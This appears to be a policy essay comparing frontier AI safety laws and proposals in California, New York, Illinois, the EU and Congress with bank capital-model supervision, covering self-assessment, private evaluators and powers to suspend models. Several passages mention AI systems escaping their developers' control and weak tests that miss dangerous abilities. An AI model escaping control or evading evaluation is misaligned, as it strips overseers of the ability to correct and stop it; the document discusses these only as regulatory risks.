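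Anthropic tried to change SB 1047. *Re Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's letter to the legislature, which proposed "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". The state would have held a developer responsible if it caused a catastrophe, without deciding what precautions it must take. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. The weakness of this approach is that a developer may be unable to pay for the damage after a catastrophe. Kaufman and the other American critics of Basel II raised a similar problem in banking when they asked who would pay the penalty if a bank was insolvent.

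凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) reproduces in Chinese a December 2026 post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends this history. Amodei had concluded that the large AI companies all detested the bill, and that the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one of them was at least neutral. He spent weeks on possible compromises and wrote most of the letter himself. He also read public choice theory, the economic study of how interest groups influence government, to see whether critics were right to warn of regulatory capture. He decided that capture is real in some industries but that the critics' argument made essentially no sense when applied to AI.

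According to Amodei, the other companies found even the amended bill too strict. Anthropic then published a cautious letter of support and Amodei called the governor, who vetoed the bill in September. Amodei still thinks compromise was the better strategy. The veto fits his view that the industry's opposition was decisive, but the concessions did not lead to a law.

### Laws that required publication

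In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that Dario Amodei had urged lawmakers in a New York Times essay to write transparency rules for AI companies instead. That September California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. The law would therefore require little change from such companies, and it would stop their rivals from abandoning the same practices. The IIF had also told supervisors in 1997 that banks already used the measurements it wanted supervisors to recognise. But the banks wanted to use those measurements to reduce an existing requirement, while Anthropic was accepting a new one.

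Amodei rejects the criticism that Anthropic settled for a weak law. In the December post, he writes that the company had earlier prepared a stronger draft, and that the bill's author had to compromise to keep at least one other large developer neutral. He adds that SB 53 made it possible to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that Anthropic played a key part in Illinois' SB 315, which he considers the strongest such law in the country. This is one participant's account of mostly private negotiations.

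Anthropic's position on New York's RAISE Act is less consistent. After the legislature passed the bill in 2025, the company complained that some key definitions were unclear and that a developer might not get a chance to correct a fault in its safety plan. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to SB 53 before she signed it. Anthropic now lists the RAISE Act among the laws it has advocated for, along with SB 53, SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice, so its complaint and its support partly concern different versions of the act.

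OpenAI focused more on avoiding separate state rules. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would spare developers from state laws. That August it asked California to treat developers as compliant with the state's rules if they had signed the EU code or agreed to federal testing.

Opposition came from other developers and from investors. Meta refused to sign the EU code, arguing that it went beyond the law it was meant to implement, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta also set up a political fund to support candidates who opposed strict state regulation of AI. A larger fund, Leading the Future, was backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigned for a single national framework in place of state laws, and against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the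 RAISE Act, which OpenAI itself would soon recommend to Congress as a model. Amodei writes that Anthropic paid for efforts to counter the fund.

### OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI published its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June 2026. The company wants Congress to adopt the requirements that SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 share, and then to preempt state laws that address the same frontier safety risks. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism" because the states try out the rules before Congress adopts them. Khan (2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision in a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology.

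Under the blueprint, a developer would write its own safety framework, assess its models for severe risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, and publish the results. An independent auditor would check once a year whether the developer was following its framework. Before releasing a model, the developer would have to submit it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body that would develop its test methods with developers. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead with it if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers would remain liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption.

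A mandatory test goes further than the voluntary checks in the White House's executive order of the same week, and much further than OpenAI's own 2025 proposal. But if a developer's framework commits it to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, the developer can choose a test too easy to reveal much and still pass the audit, because the auditor only confirms that it ran the test. Khan notes that the audit would not cover whether the developer's public reports are complete or how it decides what to leave out of them.

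CAISI's test could fill the gap if CAISI has enough staff and a reliable method. There is no agreed method yet for two of the main risks, loss of control and AI systems that speed up their own development. Khan's main worry is therefore that Congress can override state laws on the day it passes a bill, while CAISI may need years to build the tests meant to replace them. Khan also points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government staff might be able to assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private auditors.

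### Anthropic asks for a power to block models

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework. In a summary on its website, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company writes that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". In an essay with the same title, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws because nothing stronger seemed possible while AI still looked like an ordinary consumer technology. In 2024 the company had emphasised a different reason, that best practices were unsettled. Both reasons may be true, and the second still applied in June 2026, since Anthropic concedes in the framework that a mature group of independent evaluators "does not yet exist".

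Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers keep assessing their own models and publish a report on their risks at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and state in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. It would judge the risk assessment, which OpenAI's annual audit leaves out, as well as compliance with the framework.

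The framework warns against "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the least demanding evaluator. Its suggested remedies include government standards and possibly licences for evaluators, pooled funding, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators to developers. Anthropic adds that a government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself.

The agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports and evaluations, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. Possible remedies range from fines to a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could also restrict models already in use.

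Anthropic left open how strong this power should be. The agency could impose remedies itself, or it could be required to sue first, with temporary measures or a faster procedure if the danger was imminent. The company also suggested that lawmakers could start with a lighter version. It was more definite about state laws, saying that Congress should not preempt them unless the federal law was at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and then only in the specific areas the federal law covered.

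### The leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had pitched a confidential draft bill to members of Congress. In the company's first response, a spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section and blanks for the size of some penalties.

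| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's public framework | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Developers write their frameworks; CAISI develops tests with them | Developers write their frameworks; government sets standards for evaluators | Developers write their safety plans; no government standards for evaluators |
| Who checks | CAISI before release; a private auditor each year | An independent evaluator, and perhaps later a government agency | A private evaluator registered with the Commerce Department, every 180 days |
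| Who can stop a release | Nobody | An agency, either directly or through a court | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Which state laws fall | Those on the same frontier safety risks | Only those in areas covered by an equally strong federal law | Those on safety disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and on suspending models over catastrophic risk |

The draft left out most of the framework's protections against evaluator shopping. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators would certify themselves, without licences or standards. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expected evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had described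 the same danger in June. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, provides for both standards and licences.

The power to block a model was also narrower. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and had to involve either more than $1 billion of damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator that found such a risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to make its own detailed case to a federal court, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

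Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon, but there is no sign that anyone is planning an attack. Under the June framework, the agency could seek a remedy based on the evaluator's finding of a significant risk. Under the draft, the department would have to persuade a judge that the harm was imminent, and the judge might well disagree. The framework mentioned imminent danger as a reason for emergency measures, but the draft made it a condition for blocking a model at all. The framework also allowed a developer to be barred from releasing new models if it denied its evaluator proper access, which the draft's blocking power wouldn't cover.

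The court would also decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

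The draft would have preempted SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in broadly the same way as the FRONTIER Act. But it would never have allowed the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules later. It would not have affected state laws on other subjects, such as child safety and consumer protection. Hashim thinks the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research.

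### The company's defence

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of the reply. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework written as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic hoped would become law. He promised to revise the preemption text so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating developers' ability to shut down a model. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds, which came from California law.

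Cimino argued that a power to block a model needs protection against abuse, and compared the procedure to emergency court orders against unsafe workplaces. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that the workplace law lets an official get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He said regulators should take a dangerous model down before arguing about it, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He added that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

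Anthropic had a particular reason to fear abuse, because earlier in 2026 an export control directive from the Trump administration had led it to take two of its models offline for everyone. The company then argued that governments should block models only through a fair and transparent evaluation. Stanciuc reports that the draft would prohibit any agency or official other than the court from suspending a model. Cimino wrote that the draft would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. Both statements can be true only if the prohibition exempts those powers.

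Amodei makes a more general argument for courts in the December post. He writes that agencies with arbitrary power over releases do not have to follow a rigorous process and may approve too much, while agencies that must justify their decisions, for instance to a court, are often stricter in practice. The banking record partly supports him. Supervisors had wide discretion to refuse banks permission to use their models, yet they approved many that later proved faulty. But the ECB corrected those models by restricting their use, and it did not have to convince a court first. It also had its own inspectors, whereas the Commerce Department would have depended on evaluators paid by the developers.

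Amodei accepts responsibility for presenting the text in a form that looked like a complete bill and for making the preemption too broad. He writes that he had not read the text, because it was a quick attempt to help Congress and not a serious effort to pass a law. He adds that it left out new ideas about slowing AI development because the company was still working on them.

This is a reasonable explanation for an incomplete draft, but it doesn't explain why the draft lacked standards for evaluators and a broader power to block models, since Anthropic had already published both ideas in June. It also doesn't fit easily with the spokesperson's original statement, which also called the bill's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Amodei's claim that Anthropic has privately advocated exactly what it publishes is therefore wrong about the draft. The company may still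 have meant its public framework sincerely. It may have thought a weaker bill had a better chance in Congress, or put its own protection from the government first, as Hashim and Mowshowitz believe.

### The November plan and the charge of capture

Amodei had published a first essay on slowing AI development in September. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably. Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was ahead in the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

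The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sets out principles for a law. Developers would assess their own risks, but the law would also require outside testing and audits, and evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees. The government could block development that was too risky. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait of this kind on itself.

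The plan reverses the draft's approach to state laws by making federal rules mainly a minimum and letting states adopt stricter ones. Evaluators working inside a company would also learn much more than evaluators who visit every 180 days. Amodei still prefers that the government follow a fixed procedure, such as going to court, instead of having a blanket power to block models.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. Such a body could write the tests instead of individual companies, but it could stop a release only if a law gave it that power.

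*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November plan met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic's willingness to accept the rules doesn't refute the charge, because a costly rule can still help a large company if it hurts smaller rivals more. But the waiting period would apply to any company about to build a much stronger model, which at the time included Anthropic.

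In October, Cimino promised new preemption language. By December, Amodei was unsure whether Anthropic would draft legislative text again, and thought it might be better to give members of Congress an informal framework to use in their own bills. He wrote that the company would support state and federal bills, or propose amendments to them, depending on how well they matched the November principles. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and will decide which bills come to a vote.

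## What do AI laws check when a developer assesses its own risks?

American and European laws mostly check that a frontier AI developer has a safety framework and follows it. None requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, whereas a bank needs its supervisor's permission before its own model can affect its capital requirement. The laws differ in who sets the criteria, who verifies the developer's work, what happens after a failure and whether a regulator can stop relying on the developer's judgement. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, licensed private organisations would also judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are good enough.

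### Three state laws

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires a large developer to write, implement and publish its own framework, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. The framework must explain which thresholds the developer uses to decide that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests models against them and how it reduces the risk. California does not set the thresholds or choose the tests. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects employees who report violations, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

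The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million from a developer that breaks the law, but nobody is responsible for inspecting developers for violations. Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the final law left them out. The Attorney General will therefore depend heavily on employees, incident reports and what the developer publishes.

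New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the act and California's SB 53 now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The main difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office has broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so New York may eventually require more than California does.

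The version the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of the developer's framework. Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments removed the prohibition. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

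Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, closely resembles the other two laws, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start only in January 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York.

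These penalties are small for the largest developers. A company with revenue of $5 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than two hours. It may worry more about the publicity from a lawsuit than about the penalty.

### Following a framework and having a good one

The Illinois audits test whether companies comply with "their own standards", as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to hold back any model that helps novices complete more than half the steps in making a dangerous virus. An auditor can check that the developer ran the test, counted the steps correctly and held back a model that scored 60%. The auditor doesn't have to consider whether a model that scores 45% is safe to release, or whether the test included the hardest steps.

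Checking compliance is still useful because a developer racing its competitors may be tempted to shorten a test or ignore an awkward result, and an auditor with access to the records can find out. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to demonstrate that their processes work as intended. This description is fair as long as it refers to what the company itself intended.

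But if the law checks only whether developers follow their own frameworks, they have a reason to promise less. A developer that stops testing after two weeks breaks its framework if it promised three weeks, but probably not if it promised "appropriate" testing. Under SB 53, a developer can also change its framework without permission, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A bank, by contrast, needs approval before it makes a material change to its model.

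The ECB's review of banks' models shows why adequacy needs a separate check. A bank could meet the five-year minimum for data with a period that left out the financial crisis, and the ECB could still reject that period. An auditor who checked only whether the data met the minimum would have accepted it.

### The European Union's law

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) goes further than the state laws. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

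Most large developers rely on the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they meet their legal duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show this in some other way. The code's chapter on safety and security requires every signatory to examine four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory sets its own criteria for how much of each risk is acceptable. It must justify those criteria and not go ahead if the risk exceeds them.

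A signatory sends its framework to the Commission's AI Office and normally sends a report on each model by the time of release, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. It must also have independent external evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find qualified evaluators. The second exception may matter for some years, because Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that a mature group of such evaluators did not yet exist.

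The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $5 billion could be fined up to $150 million.

European officials can therefore challenge the quality of an assessment as well as a failure to follow a framework. But they have no official threshold for judging that quality, so they would have to argue that a particular test or safeguard was inadequate. The company would probably know more about its model than they do.

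### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, would require large developers to hire a private auditor every year to check that they comply with their own frameworks. The very largest would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are adequate. This assessment would cover models used only internally as well as those released.

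The department's Under Secretary for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill's enactment. A developer would still choose its own risk thresholds, though the regulations might narrow the choice. Each verification organisation would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a licence, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part of its plan adequate.

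The bill defines adequate protection as enough "to ensure that the anticipated benefits of a frontier model" outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an evaluator expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits and thinks a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion.

| Chance of a catastrophe | Expected loss | Result with benefits of $100 billion | Result with benefits of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
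| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | Passes | Passes |
| 1 in 200 | $50 billion | Passes | Fails |
| 1 in 50 | $200 billion | Fails | Fails |

A developer could therefore justify a good deal of danger by taking an optimistic view of a model's benefits, and the people at risk may not be the ones who benefit. The capital formula for bank loans has no term for benefits, so a bank must hold the same capital against a loan however useful the loan is.

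The verification organisation would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would carry out any recommended corrections, and the organisation would then have seven days to say whether the plan was good enough. A developer that refused access, failed to respond or misled the government could be fined up to $1 million a day.

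The bill sets no penalty for a developer that responds on time but leaves the problem uncorrected. It directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules might close the gap. If they don't, the government's main remedy is an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce could issue only if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined in the bill as present or impending.

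A verification organisation that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could immediately suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, without hearing the developer first if there was no time. The developer could then ask for a hearing, which the Secretary would have to hold and decide within 30 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Except for constitutional claims, a court could review the matter only after the final order. Anthropic's leaked draft would have required the department to persuade a court first.

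Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an order. The Secretary could act quickly, but only against a risk of that kind. If an evaluator found that a developer's tests could not detect dangerous abilities, but had no evidence that a catastrophe was near, the Secretary could not issue an order.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action in early September. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

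The bill's timetable could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. Developers would have a year from enactment to publish their frameworks and arrange compliance audits, and the adequacy assessments would start a year after the department licensed the first organisation to do them. The bar on state laws has no such delay. It covers laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and the bill doesn't make clear whether that includes laws already in force. If it does, SB 53 could lapse months before the federal rules replaced it.

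### The Senate's unpublished draft

In September 2026 Reuters reported that senators were negotiating a different approach. Developers would have a legal duty, called a duty of care, to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Commerce Secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The draft would override state AI laws.

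A duty of care would apply whatever a developer had written in its framework, much like the prohibition that New York removed. It would have a similar weakness, because nobody would know exactly what it required until an official or a court applied it. The senators had published no text by mid-September, and their talks had stalled by the end of the month. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said any committee vote on amendments would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

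### What a regulator can fall back on

The table puts the laws and the House bill beside bank model permission.

| | Who sets the criteria? | Approval first? | Who verifies? | What follows a failure? | Can the regulator withdraw its reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank model permission | Regulators set the formula and standards; the bank supplies estimates | Yes | The supervisor, after the bank's own validation | Corrections, limits on the model, more capital | Yes; the bank returns to a simpler approach |
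| SB 53 | The developer | No | No required outside verifier | Penalty of up to $1 million | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The developer; a state office can add rules | No | No required outside verifier | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| SB 315 | The developer | No | A private auditor, for compliance only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| EU AI Act and Code | The developer, within the Code's outline | No | External evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office if it chooses | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; orders to reduce risk | Partly; the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
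| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Government sets minimums for frameworks; evaluators propose tests | No | A private auditor for compliance; a licensed organisation for adequacy | Daily fines for some violations; emergency orders | Partly; the government can suspend a model or revoke an evaluator's licence |

The last column matters most. A bank without permission to use its own model still has a capital requirement, because the regulator has already written another method. For a £100 million loan to an unrated company, this standardised approach requires £8 million of capital. The bank can still make the loan, and the supervisor can decline to rely on the bank's own figure of, say, £4 million without having to prove it wrong.

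A developer with a weak framework usually has no such rule to fall back on. If officials in California think a developer's tests are too easy, they have no official tests to impose instead. The EU has come closest to having a fallback, because the Commission could have written its own common rules if the AI Office had found the Code of Practice inadequate. But the Commission accepted the Code in August 2025. If it rejects a developer's assessment today, it has to work out what that developer should do instead, or restrict the model.

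This makes it harder for an AI regulator to refuse. When a bank supervisor refuses, the bank loses some capital relief. An AI regulator whose only power is to block a model must either accept the developer's assessment or keep a product from customers and justify that decision to a large company and perhaps a court. Regulators facing that choice will probably accept many doubtful assessments.

Supervisors can also apply only part of the fallback. When the ECB doubted banks' estimates of losses after default, it often required them to use values no lower than the fixed ones in the foundation approach. An AI equivalent might be a standard set of safeguards for any model whose developer could not show that fewer were enough. Regulators would first have to agree on the safeguards, but the 1988 risk weights show that such a rule can be crude and still serve its purpose.

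The fallback rule was easier to write for banks than it is for AI developers. Regulators could require more capital without knowing exactly how a loan might go wrong, because capital absorbs losses from almost any cause. No single AI safeguard protects against such a wide range of failures. Restricting access to a model, for instance, may keep terrorists from using it, but does little if the model escapes its developer's control during internal use.

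### Can private evaluators replace supervisors?

Private evaluators can inspect a company, but they may be reluctant to criticise a client. Under SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays them. The House bill prohibits payment that depends on the result of a compliance audit and bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. An auditor that is too strict can still expect to lose the client.

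The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and left one under the usual system. In the other group, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated some of the measurements as a check, and in the second year these auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

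Under the usual system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was about 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive honest reports. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference didn't come only from hiring better people.

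The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the bonuses. The repeat measurements would also be hard to copy in AI. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but two competent evaluators might disagree about whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and they would have no official limit to compare their results with.

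Still, the conflict of interest is the same, and it may be worse in AI because evaluators have so few possible clients. If there are about five frontier developers, as Khan counts them, an evaluator that loses one loses up to a fifth of its possible market. Assigning evaluators at random would weaken the pressure to keep clients, but it could also send a difficult model to an unqualified evaluator, which is why Anthropic suggested drawing only from highly rated ones.

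The FRONTIER Act has some of the features tested in Gujarat. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check an earlier one, much as the engineers repeated the auditors' readings. The department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had failed to correct it. But the bill does not require evaluators to be randomly assigned or centrally paid. It also protects licensed organisations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Evaluators may need that protection to take on the work, since a small one couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster, but it leaves loss of the licence as the main penalty for carelessness.

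Finance has already tried private evaluators paid by the companies they assess. Credit rating agencies, whose ratings Basel II used in its standardised approach, earn most of their fees from the companies whose securities they rate. Before 2008 they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that they later downgraded. Poor models were partly to blame as well as the fees, but the agencies' independence from the banks that held the securities was not enough to make the ratings reliable.

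Evaluators also see less than a supervisor can. The understatement of risk in Germany showed up only in a comparison of data from many banks, which an evaluator with one or two clients couldn't make. Under the House bill, the Under Secretary would receive every organisation's reports and could compare them, with enough staff who understood them.

Private evaluators could therefore do much of a supervisor's inspection work, but somebody still has to choose between conflicting findings and order changes. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations made a similar point in a September letter to the Senate, which asked for mandatory independent audits and for the government, rather than the companies, to set the safety standards. If a company sets its own standards, even a completely independent auditor can only check whether it kept its own promises.

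### Should developers need approval first?

One objection to pre-approval is that nobody can yet measure the risks well enough. A regulator might block a safe model because of a bad test, or approve a dangerous one and give the public false confidence. Anthropic made a version of this argument against SB 1047 in 2024, when it said nobody knew which precautions worked best.

Bank regulators drew the opposite conclusion from a similar problem. The Basel Committee turned down full credit risk models because banks could not show that the models worked. If the tests for an AI model are unreliable, the developer's own decision to release it has no better basis than a regulator's would. But the Committee could refuse with little disruption, because banks went on lending under the existing rules. If an AI regulator demanded reliable measurements and had no such rules to fall back on, it might have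 to stop every new model, including some that were safer than the models they would replace.

Delay is a stronger objection to review in AI than it was in banking. No American bank finished its parallel run before 2014, but a frontier model can be out of date within a year. A long review could keep useful models from researchers and from people who defend computer systems against attack.

However, bank supervisors approve a method rather than each loan. The bank then uses that method on thousands of loans and needs new approval only for material changes. An AI regulator could likewise approve a developer's tests and thresholds, and let the developer release any model that passed them. This would avoid most of the delay for routine updates. It would work less well for models with new kinds of abilities, which worry people most, because the approved tests might not cover those abilities.

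Governments also lack people who can judge the assessments. The ECB took more than four years to review a selection of banks' models, and it had far more experience with default rates than any agency has with AI systems that escape control. Private evaluators can pay higher salaries and may grow faster, but they recruit from the same small group of experts, so hiring them doesn't solve the shortage. The government also still needs its own specialists to license the evaluators and understand their reports.

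As Khan argues, a public team would not have to be very large, because there are so few frontier developers. Developers could pay for it, as euro-area banks pay fees for the ECB's supervision. The FRONTIER Act would also charge large developers a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them.

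## Does self-assessment favour the largest firms?

In banking, self-assessment favoured the largest firms. A bank with an approved internal model usually needed less capital for its safest loans than a bank without one, and the banks that could afford to get approval were mostly large. The best evidence comes from British mortgages. AI laws require self-assessment rather than granting it as a privilege, and most of the requirements fall on the largest developers. Those companies could still benefit, but only indirectly, and there is much less evidence that they do.

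### Why small banks stay on the standardised approach

Much of the cost of an internal model doesn't depend on how many loans the bank uses it for. In a letter to American regulators, ICBA (2007), an association of nearly 5,000 community banks, cited figures from 19 of the banks in the QIS-4 study. Those 19 banks expected to spend a total of $791 million on implementing Basel II, an average of about $42 million each.

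Suppose a model costs £40 million and cuts a bank's capital requirement by an amount equal to 1.5% of its loans. A manager who compares a 12% cost of equity with a 3% cost of debt would value each £100 of capital saved at £9 a year. A bank with £100 billion of loans would then gain £135 million a year and recover the cost of the model in about four months. A bank with £1 billion of loans would gain £1.35 million a year and need about 30 years. Even if the smaller bank could build a simpler system for £10 million, it would need more than seven years to recover the cost.

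The large bank can pass on some of the saving by charging less for safe loans. Kupiec warned in 2001 that risky loans would then move to the banks with the simplest systems. Repullo and Suarez, in *Loan Pricing Under Basel Capital Requirements*, made the same prediction using a theoretical model of business lending.

*Bank Size and Risk-Taking under Basel II* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2006) describes a different route to the same problem, through deposits. In its model, one large bank competes with many small local banks for savers. Each bank invests in either a safe project or a risky one. The risky project returns less on average but more if it succeeds, and depositors bear much of the loss if it fails.

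For example, suppose £100 invested in the safe project pays £150 with 90% probability, while £100 invested in the risky project pays £175 with 60% probability. A failed project pays nothing. The bank's owners keep whatever is left after repaying depositors.

| Owed to depositors | Owners' average gain, safe project | Owners' average gain, risky project |
|---|---|---|
| £90 | £54 | £51 |
| £110 | £36 | £39 |

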